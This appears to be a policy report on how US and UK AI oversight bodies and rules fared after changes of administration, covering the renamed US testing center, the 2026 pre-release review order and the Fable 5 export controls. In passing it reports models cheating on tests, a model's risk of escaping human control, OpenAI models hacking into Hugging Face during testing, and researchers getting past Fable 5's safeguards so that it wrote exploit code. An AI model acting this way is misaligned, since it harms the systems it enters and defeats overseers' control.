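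Commerce removed the controls on model weights but kept the worldwide reach of US controls on certain foreign-made chips and an exception for chip manufacturing, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also added two license requirements. Exporters now need a license to supply chips to data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and to send advanced chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, unless the recipient is a qualifying American company. The Trump administration was willing to control chip exports but wanted narrower controls than Biden's worldwide system.

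Publication made the Diffusion Rule slower to repeal than the draft rule on compute reporting, but it did not make companies comply. If a reporting duty went unenforced for 18 months, companies might file no reports in that time, even though the duty was still law.

### How much did the legal basis matter?

The legal basis seems at first to explain the results well. The guidance and the inventories continued, and statutes required both. The new administration ended the compute-reporting requirement and the chip rule, which statutes permitted but did not require.

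Chief AI Officers do not fit this pattern. The order that created them was revoked, and OMB could have dropped them without breaking either statute. It kept them because they were useful to an administration that wanted agencies to adopt AI faster. Friedler and Selbst explain the memoranda as a whole in a similar way, arguing that a government with dozens of agencies needs a document that turns general principles into instructions staff can follow, whoever is president.

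The survival of the inventories is weak evidence that a statute helps a rule last, because Trump had ordered them himself before Congress wrote them into law and might well have kept them without the statute. The statute would matter more under a president who wanted to stop publishing them.

The treatment of discrimination provides better evidence. The administration removed the duty to promote equity, which it opposed, but the 2020 Act still required guidance on bias. OMB cited the Act in M-25-21 when it required agencies to "mitigate any unlawful discrimination". This aim is narrower than M-24-10's, and OMB might have included it without the Act. But it suggests that a statute can preserve a minimum requirement even when the people applying it have different priorities.

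The measures also differed in whom they burdened. The guidance and inventories mostly made work for federal agencies, while compute reporting and the Diffusion Rule imposed duties on private companies, which the administration wanted to regulate less. None of these cases shows what happens when a new administration wants to completely end something that a statute requires.

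## The US AI Safety Institute and its two renamings

The US center that tests AI models has had three names in three years. The Commerce Department founded it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The center stayed open after the revocation of Executive Order 14110. Its mission narrowed after the change of president, but most of the upheaval in its leadership and publishing came in 2026, more than a year into Trump's term.

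### Founding and first agreements

The Commerce Department announced the institute during the AI Safety Summit in Britain on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It needed no act of Congress because the department placed it inside NIST, which already had the legal authority and budget to study AI. According to the EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*, Elizabeth Kelly was appointed as the first director in February 2024, and the first budget was $10 million. By December 2024, more than 280 organizations had joined a consortium that worked with the institute.

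The institute had no power to demand access to a model. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The institute would suggest ways to make the models safer. The US and UK institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published their results in November and December 2024.

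In October 2024, Biden signed a national security memorandum that made the institute the government's main point of contact for AI developers on voluntary testing. The Trump administration later kept this role and described it in similar words.

### Losses in early 2025

Kelly left in February 2025, within weeks of the inauguration. The US delegation to that month's AI summit in Paris did not include the institute's technical staff. Press reports described plans to dismiss several hundred of NIST's probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires and have few job protections. The institute had hired most of its staff within the previous year, so it was more exposed to such cuts than NIST's older laboratories, as any new body would be, even one established by statute.

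In March 2025, before the institute was renamed, NIST sent members of the consortium a revised agreement that no longer listed AI safety or AI fairness among the skills it wanted from them.

### The first renaming

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced the new name on 3 June 2025. He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." According to the trade publication MeriTalk, officials said that dropping "safety" reflected a shift toward innovation and standards.

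Commerce set out the institute's original aims in its founding announcement and in a strategic vision of May 2024. The aims of June 2025 remain almost unchanged on NIST's web page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

| | AI Safety Institute, 2023–24 | The center since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advance the science and practice of AI safety | Help industry with testing and joint research on "harnessing and securing" commercial AI |
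| Risks | Dangerous capabilities, but also discrimination and threats to privacy | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Same |
| Guidelines | Safety testing, reducing risks, identifying AI-made content | Measuring and improving security |
| Foreign models | Not a stated priority | Assess adversaries' models, including hidden backdoors and foreign influence |
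| Work abroad | Cooperate with other countries' safety institutes | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology and seek US dominance of standards |

The center kept its technical core of voluntary agreements, model testing, and testing guidance. It also kept working on the risks of weapons and cyberattacks, which had been central to the institute's tests from the start. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who wants to codify the center, said it had "many of the same functions" under both administrations.

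The work on foreign models was the main addition. Lutnick also told the center to argue abroad against overregulation of American models, which fits awkwardly with its job of measuring those models' risks.

The center's mission no longer covers discrimination, privacy or the labeling of AI-made content. The word "demonstrable" could also exclude risks that nobody has yet shown to exist, such as a model escaping human control, although testing is one way to find out whether such risks exist. In practice, the center has interpreted its mission more broadly. Its research blog has covered models that cheat on tests, and in autumn 2026 it published practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and evaluate models, according to NIST's news page.

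Some reactions to the June 2025 change were favorable. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, welcomed the center's continued focus on security flaws and model evaluation, and said the challenge now was to give it enough resources and authority.

The center's priorities continued to move after that. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas:

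- spreading the use of AI through the US economy
- shaping conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI
- tracking competition with China
- helping users deploy American AI securely
- protecting American AI from adversaries

Testing can serve several of these aims, but only the last two are about security, and none is the general one of finding out whether American models are dangerous. The formal mission did not change, so the official description does not show the difference in emphasis.

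### Why it outlived Executive Order 14110

The order gave tasks to the commerce secretary and NIST, and Commerce set up the institute partly to carry them out, but the order did not create or name the institute. When Trump revoked the order, some of the institute's tasks were no longer required, but it kept its staff, its agreements with developers and its place in NIST's budget. Closing the institute would have required a separate decision by Lutnick.

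He could have done so with an internal instruction, so the legal form explains only why the institute did not close automatically. It survived because the new administration had a use for it, which is also why OMB kept the Chief AI Officers after the revocation. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong model on the day of the inauguration, and the government wanted to know how it compared with American models. The center published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025.

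The administration could also regard the work as partly its own. Americans for Responsible Innovation traces NIST's evaluation of advanced AI to Trump's first term. The leading developers also wanted the center to continue. In June 2026, OpenAI called on the government to strengthen it. A company that works with the center voluntarily can stop if the tests become a burden.

In January 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that a law to codify the center was "an important part" of the administration's AI agenda. He wanted the center to concentrate on standards. At the same hearing, Obernolte also supported keeping the center but put more weight on model evaluation.

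### Three leaders in four months

In April 2026, Commerce appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director. The White House pushed him out four days after he started. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) cites a report in The Hill that he was removed because of his ties to Anthropic. The administration was in a dispute with the company, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

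Chris Fall replaced Burns and resigned in July. A Commerce spokesperson confirmed the resignation but gave no reason. According to The Hill, his appointment was always meant to be temporary. NIST director Arvind Raman became the center's acting director while keeping his NIST post. The center still had no permanent head in November.

No statute governs the director's post, so the director has no fixed term and a president can remove them without cause. A statute would not necessarily limit that power, since presidents can dismiss the heads of most agencies Congress created. But it could set qualifications for the post or require the government to tell Congress why a director had left.

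The removals also affected the center's standing. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, says the center "has been sidelined", though it is not under threat. Fall's office appears to have tested one Anthropic model days before the government restricted access to it, but the results seem to have had little influence on the decision. When the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, it did not name the center among the agencies involved.

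### Agreements that disappeared from a website

The center had meanwhile expanded its testing. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which cover joint research and the testing of models before and after release. The center had also renegotiated earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directives.

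In May 2026, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explaining why. The removal did not end the agreements, and two people familiar with the center told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models. But if outsiders cannot see that a voluntary agreement exists, they are unlikely to notice when it lapses.

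The institute and Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, announced an agreement in February 2025, shortly after Kelly's departure, and it continued through both renamings. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the agreement's first product, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both legitimate and harmful uses. Government officials chose the subject. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem. The best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly, and models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might be dangerous.

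Scale keeps DualChem's questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them. The center could therefore check for drift by running DualChem on every major new model and publishing the scores each year, though it is not required to.

### What the center stopped publishing

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed an order on voluntary pre-release review, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials behind the pause. He works in the White House rather than the Commerce Department. Officials had grown worried that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible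 Time* summarizes the Journal's story.

A testing body can reasonably keep some results secret, because a report that explains how a model finds software flaws, or which requests get past its safeguards, could help an attacker. But it can withhold these details and still publish an overall score, as the center had done before.

The extent of the pause is disputed. The center published at least some research after the reported instruction, although ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, said in November that it had stopped. On 17 July, more than five weeks after the instruction, the center released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from a Chinese company. The assessment described GLM-5.2's safeguards as mixed and found the model about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released seven months earlier. The full report, CAISI's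 *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), is 21 pages long. The center and the UK institute also evaluated Kimi K3, another Chinese model, in July.

In August, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, identified a narrower gap, saying that the center had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation’s (CAISI) Lack*, 2026). The key findings on GLM-5.2 fit this description, since they cover abilities and safeguards but not political content. Foreign influence is still part of the center's written mission.

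The simplest explanation that fits these accounts is that the center stopped publishing results on American models and on the political content of Chinese ones, but kept publishing general guidance and other results on Chinese models. The instruction is not public, so this is an inference. The center has also kept asking for outside comments, and its draft guide on measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task, is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

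American models may have been missing from the public record for longer. The center's best-known evaluations since its first renaming are of Chinese models: DeepSeek's in September 2025 and May 2026, then GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Developers can publish a tester's findings in the reports they release with new models. Transformer found that the reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the UK institute and none discovered by the American center. The center may have reported flaws privately, but the public has no series of results for American models to compare over time, and comparisons of Chinese models are now missing one model.

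### Questions from Congress

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, was among the first to object. On 26 June, he wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios asking that the center's research be published "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) argued that open results help other researchers, and that the DeepSeek evaluations had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He supported a role for the National Security Agency, which the June order had put in charge of important parts of the new testing, but wanted it to work alongside the center.

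Democrats followed with questions in August. On August 4, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) announced a letter from five senators asking how the administration judged a model's risk to national security. On August 13, Khanna (2026) asked Lutnick about the missing director and results.

Letters like these have limited force when they come from the minority party. In October, House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026) quoted Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, as saying that Commerce had not formally answered any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. Her complaint covered the whole department, not only AI, and she set a deadline of 6 November. From January 2027, Democrats will chair the House committees and can issue subpoenas, which are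 much harder for a department to ignore.

The center had no legal deadline to meet, so members of Congress had to rely on newspaper reports to learn that it had received an instruction.

### The order on "super intelligence"

The second renaming came from an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. A week earlier, Trump had argued at the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on social media to choose between "super" and "superior", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super".

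The order covers letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). It exempts existing rules, contracts and grants, and applies only as far as the law allows. NIST retitled its main AI page "Super intelligence" the next day. By late October the center had its new name, and the new term had spread to the Pentagon (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, so some experts find the official name more aspirational than accurate.

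The second renaming changed little at the center except the wording. Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, a page about one of the university's partners, preserves the opening sentence of the center's 2025 mission. The current version is the same except that "SI" replaces "AI". The first renaming came with new priorities, while the second applied a government-wide instruction to the center because its name contained "AI".

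The order could still have legal consequences. It defines super intelligence as whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, and Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. But Kratsios had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the statutory one. Only Congress can make that change. If it adopted a narrower definition, laws that rely on it would apply to fewer systems, even if their other provisions stayed the same.

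The center's older reports also keep the name it had when it wrote them, so anyone following its results since 2023 now has to search under three names.

### Informal reporting to the White House

Two former officials said in the Associated Press story of 8 November that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center, so it remains unclear which office was involved and what exactly was requested.

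Critics fear that White House staff could ask the center to soften a finding that would embarrass an American company, or to delay it until after a product launch. They have some grounds for concern, because in 2026 the White House had already removed one director and helped to stop the public reports. If the reporting line is informal, there may also be no document that a congressional committee or an inspector general could later request.

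Others see an opportunity in direct contact with the White House, which could make the center more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. The center is a small office three levels down in Commerce, and it has trouble getting the attention of people who make decisions about AI, as the restrictions on Anthropic's models had shown. The story mentions no extra funding so far.

The two readings are compatible, since the center could gain influence and lose some freedom to report what it finds. The center was never legally independent, although the story calls it an independent division. The commerce secretary could always direct its work, and the president could direct the secretary. In practice, its independence depended on the habits of its parent agency, NIST, which has long been known for neutral technical work. An informal request can weaken those habits without breaking any rule.

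It should be easier to tell which effect is stronger if the center publishes a critical assessment of an American model or if its budget grows.

### Money and staff compared with the UK institute

Published comparisons of the American and British budgets seem to conflict. The Associated Press puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's. Transformer says the UK institute has almost six times the center's funding.

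The gap comes mainly from how each counts American money. Congress provided $10 million for the center for fiscal 2026. The center also received a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for technology projects. Transformer adds half of the loan to the yearly appropriation:

- Associated Press: $10 million × 8 = about $80 million for the UK institute
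- Transformer: $15 million × 6 = about $90 million, or a little less, because the ratio is "almost" six

Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The one-to-eight ratio is better for comparing the money each body can expect from year to year, and the one-to-six ratio is better for comparing what they could spend in 2026. Once the loan runs out, the center's funding will return to $10 million unless Congress provides more.

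The institute had the same amount in March 2024, so its regular funding has not grown while models have become far more capable and the center has taken on new work. The amount is about 0.5% of the $1.85 billion that Congress gave NIST for 2026. *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a FedScoop coverage page, reports that Kratsios told lawmakers the center would benefit from more resources and that Obernolte suggested close to $100 million a year.

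The difference in staff is smaller. According to Transformer, the UK institute has more than three times as many people as the American center. If it also has almost six times the money, it spends up to twice as much per employee and can probably afford more computing power and outside research. The Associated Press says that the American center has lost people but doesn't say how many. Transformer still rated the center's technical staff among the strongest in Washington and identified its head of AI safety as Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher.

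### Which changes came with the new president?

The change of president best explains what happened between January and June 2025. Kelly left, the center's aims moved from safety toward security and competition, and its mission no longer covered discrimination. OMB's guidance changed in similar ways at about the same time, which suggests a common policy. The new administration also made the cuts to probationary staff, but these affected much of the federal government and were not aimed at AI testing.

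Trump and Lutnick were still president and commerce secretary in 2026, so a handover cannot explain that year's events. The center lost a director over the dispute with Anthropic. The halt in publishing followed worries about what new models could do and a struggle inside the government over who should test them. Fall's reasons for leaving are unknown, and the second renaming came from the president's choice of words. A body that exists by executive decision can therefore be disrupted at any point in a president's term if senior officials change their minds or start to compete for its work.

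The center's testing has so far been more durable than its name, leadership or public reports. Its specialists still test developers' models, but developers provide access voluntarily, and the public can see much less of the results than it could in December 2024.

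## Pre-release model review under the executive order of June 2026

Trump revoked the compute-reporting requirement on his first day in office. Just over 16 months later, on 2 June 2026, he signed Executive Order 14409, which invites AI developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. Developers can refuse the review, but within four weeks of the order, the government had effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to delay a third.

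### Mythos and the draft order

The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic previewed in April 2026, prompted the order. The model can find complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic said it had already found thousands of flaws (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

By May, the US center had already run more than 40 evaluations under its voluntary agreements, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Some developers supplied versions with weaker safeguards, which let testers see what the underlying model could do. The Commerce Department was thus testing models before the order, although *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a note from the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release. The order gave intelligence and cybersecurity agencies the leading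 role.

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that officials disagreed about how strict and how mandatory the scheme should be, which delayed the order for weeks in May. A draft would have given the government up to 90 days with each model. Companies objected that this would slow releases, and the final order allows 30, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Thirty days is probably enough to run existing tests, but it leaves little time to design new ones if a model does something unexpected.

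### How the order works

The order gave officials 60 days to set up the scheme. Its text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes these steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities", together with a threshold.
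2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building meets the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting White House advisers and other officials, whether to designate it a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

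The 30-day period comes before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. For example, a developer that plans to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November could give it to the government on 1 September. Officials would then have two months before the public could use it.

The order does not require developers to do any of this, and it says that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing. It also cites no particular statute. An essay in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed a licensing system without one, and that courts would quickly have blocked any attempt.

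The benchmark measures only hacking ability, not help with biological weapons or the risk that a model escapes human control, both of which the 2023 order covered. Developers can still let the US center test for these dangers under separate agreements. The new order gives NIST only a consulting role and does not name the center.

The order also provides no money. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order relies on existing appropriations and that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the new clearinghouse on software flaws.

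### The unpublished framework

The framework for the scheme was due by 1 August. A White House official said it was complete by then, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but the administration did not publish it. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on 4 August. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) listed in *The Many Open Questions* what outsiders did not know about it.

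It is therefore hard to say which companies have joined. Nolan (2026) writes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but the government has not released a list of participants. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that in late August the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

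Nolan's account, based on other press reports and people familiar with the discussions, gives the main terms:

- The framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risks".
- Developers submit a version that is close to ready for launch.
- Officials from several parts of the government run the review.
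- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access, and the developer's own employees have limited use of it.

The framework leaves out open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. This may matter little for Chinese models, because their developers would be unlikely to volunteer and American officials can test the models after release, as the US center did with GLM-5.2. But an American developer cannot recall weights once it has published them, so testing before release is more valuable for an open model than for a closed one. Some open-weight developers worry that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

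A standard based on the state of the art can also rise as models improve. Suppose a model qualifies for review in 2026 because it is among the best at breaking into computer networks. Another company releases an equally capable model in 2027, when the leading models are much better. The second model could do as much damage, but it might no longer count as state-of-the-art and could escape review. A fixed threshold would prevent this. The NSA's benchmark may contain one, but outsiders cannot check because the benchmark is classified.

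Review just before launch misses harm that occurs during development. In summer 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI researchers traced the incident to tests of an unreleased model in early May. The reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have required developers to report training runs planned for the next six months, so officials could have asked about the developer's precautions much earlier.

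The government has good reason to keep its test questions secret, as Scale does with DualChem, but this doesn't explain why the public cannot know which developers take part or what happens when a model fails. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Companies outside the meetings also cannot tell whether the framework applies to them, because they cannot read its text.

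AI companies also entered a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026, the day Trump signed the order on "super intelligence", and a Super Intelligence Force was announced in October. A voluntary accord is worth more if someone other than the companies checks whether they keep their promises.

### The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The government first used compulsion ten days after the order. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then got around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

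On 12 June, Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for certain exports. The letter covered access to either model by any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it shut off both models for everyone. It reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

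#### Was the danger serious enough?

Anthropic said it was not. In its tests, less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter.

The government defended the decision without publishing its evidence. S&P Global reported that the Commerce official in charge of export controls said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. A senior White House official told Politico anonymously that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us." Outsiders cannot judge between these accounts without seeing the government's evaluation.

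#### The legal basis

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the two powers Commerce relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export regulation also lets it require a license when an item might reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The letter went much further, applying to foreign nationals from any country.

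It was also doubtful that using a model over the internet counted as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user does not receive the underlying technology. A bill in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought Commerce lacked it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers Commerce's best available reply, which is that a foreign company could acquire some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights. The company would send the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The essay finds this reply unconvincing because a program's source code can also be reconstructed from the compiled version, yet the rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the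 United States exclude compiled software.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada challenged the letter in court on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

#### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

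Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless requests more often. According to Lutnick's letter, the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Anthropic also publicly committed to giving designated agencies early access to important new models and their safeguards, and to providing staff and computing power to help with testing.

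The controls lasted 18 days. Commerce imposed and lifted them by letter, without needing formal approval from the State, Defense or Energy departments, which review ordinary export license applications. The episode gave other developers a strong reason to cooperate but little guidance on how to avoid the same treatment.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, were still working on the framework when they asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. They did not order it to. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but on 26 June it released the model to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

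OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) confirmed that the government had asked for the limit. The company said it was cooperating because this seemed like the quickest route to a wide release, but it opposed making the arrangement permanent.

The US center ran further tests while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide for themselves when to release a model.

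The official was right about the law, since the government cited no power to stop GPT-5.6. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, which gave it good reason to agree. OpenAI had also been showing the model to the government for about a month before the limited launch, so officials had it for roughly six weeks before the public did.

### How the measures differ

The table compares the 2023 requirement with the two instruments of June 2026, the executive order and the letter to Anthropic. The request to OpenAI was not a separate legal instrument.

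| | Compute-reporting requirement, 2023 | Order of June 2026 | Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of very large models and owners of very large clusters | Developers that choose to take part | Anthropic |
| Trigger | Compute, used or planned | Hacking ability, on a classified benchmark | Commerce's judgment of the risk |
| Binding? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What the government gets | Reports, including the developer's own test results | Access to the model before release | Control over who may use the model |
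| Recipient | Commerce | The NSA and other agencies | Commerce, through license applications |
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | The president's general authority | Export Control Reform Act and export regulations |
| How it can end | A president revokes the order | A president revokes the order, or developers stop taking part | Commerce withdraws it, or a court strikes it down |

The 2026 order goes further than the old requirement in one respect, by letting officials run their own tests on any model a developer submits. The main losses are the duty to report and the advance notice of training. The government also no longer regularly collects information on how developers protect their weights, which matters because a thief who copies the weights can remove a model's safeguards.

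### Did oversight return, or only intervention?

These events give some support to the view that governments return to oversight when AI becomes dangerous enough, whoever is in power. Trump had promised to regulate AI less, but his officials set up a scheme to examine models before release and took one model off the market.

People who disagree about regulation have described the result in similar terms. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, called it a de facto licensing system, as did *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's rules. If they are right, revoking the 2023 order freed the industry from federal control only briefly.

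But the government acted only after a particular model had alarmed it. If the compute-reporting requirement had still been in force, and Mythos had been large enough to trigger it, Anthropic would have had to report the planned training and its own tests of the model's hacking ability. Officials might then have had more time to prepare, though they may have learned much of this anyway through Anthropic's existing voluntary testing agreement with the US center. The requirement would have made more difference with a developer that had no such agreement.

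A voluntary scheme also works worst with the developers that most need checking. A careless company has more to lose from review than a careful one, and it can decline to submit a model or submit a version that doesn't show everything the final product can do. The government can threaten export controls to bring reluctant companies in, but the Atlantic Council essay warns that companies may stop sharing information if their disclosures can lead to restrictions. A reporting duty reduces this problem by making it illegal to withhold the required information.

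The essay proposes that Congress write the criteria for restricting a model into statute. Officials would have to send a written finding of broad, ongoing harm to congressional committees within 48 hours, and an emergency order would expire after 30 days unless they renewed it with new evidence. These rules would have required the government to explain its action against Fable 5, but would not have prevented that action, which ended well within 30 days. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute set out a fair and transparent process.

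The argument that oversight will return on its own is therefore stronger for emergency intervention than for routine reporting. A government can improvise an intervention in a day, as Lutnick did on 12 June. A series of comparable reports takes years to build up, and the 2026 order does not require developers to file any. The next president could revoke the order on the first day in office, or keep it and raise the classified threshold until almost no model qualified.

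## The UK AI Safety Institute after the 2024 change of government

Britain's AI Safety Institute has outlasted two prime ministers, a change of ruling party and the department that housed it, although Parliament never passed a law to create it. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 left it unchanged for seven months, then renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its stated remit. The institute continued its research on the dangers of advanced models, but its access to those models is less secure because it depends on American companies and the White House.

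### From taskforce to institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, gave it an initial £100 million, and chose the technology investor Ian Hogarth to lead it. In June, Sunak said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models. That November, at the AI Safety Summit, he turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, a unit inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

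| Date | Prime minister | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Sunak (Conservative) | The government announces the taskforce |
| November 2023 | Sunak | The taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute |
| July 2024 | Starmer (Labour) | The new government keeps the institute |
| February 2025 | Starmer | The technology secretary renames it the AI Security Institute |
| July 2026 | Burnham (Labour) | The new prime minister moves it to the center of government |

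In August 2024, Labour shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying nobody had budgeted for them. It kept the institute, which had no more legal protection than the supercomputer but cost much less. Labour had also just promised to regulate the companies whose models the institute tested, so it needed people who understood those models.

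### The renaming of February 2025

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the press release for the announcement, describes these changes:

- The institute would concentrate on serious risks to security, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.
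- A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. One of its first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child abuse.
- The institute would assess frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence.
- It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, "open or closed".

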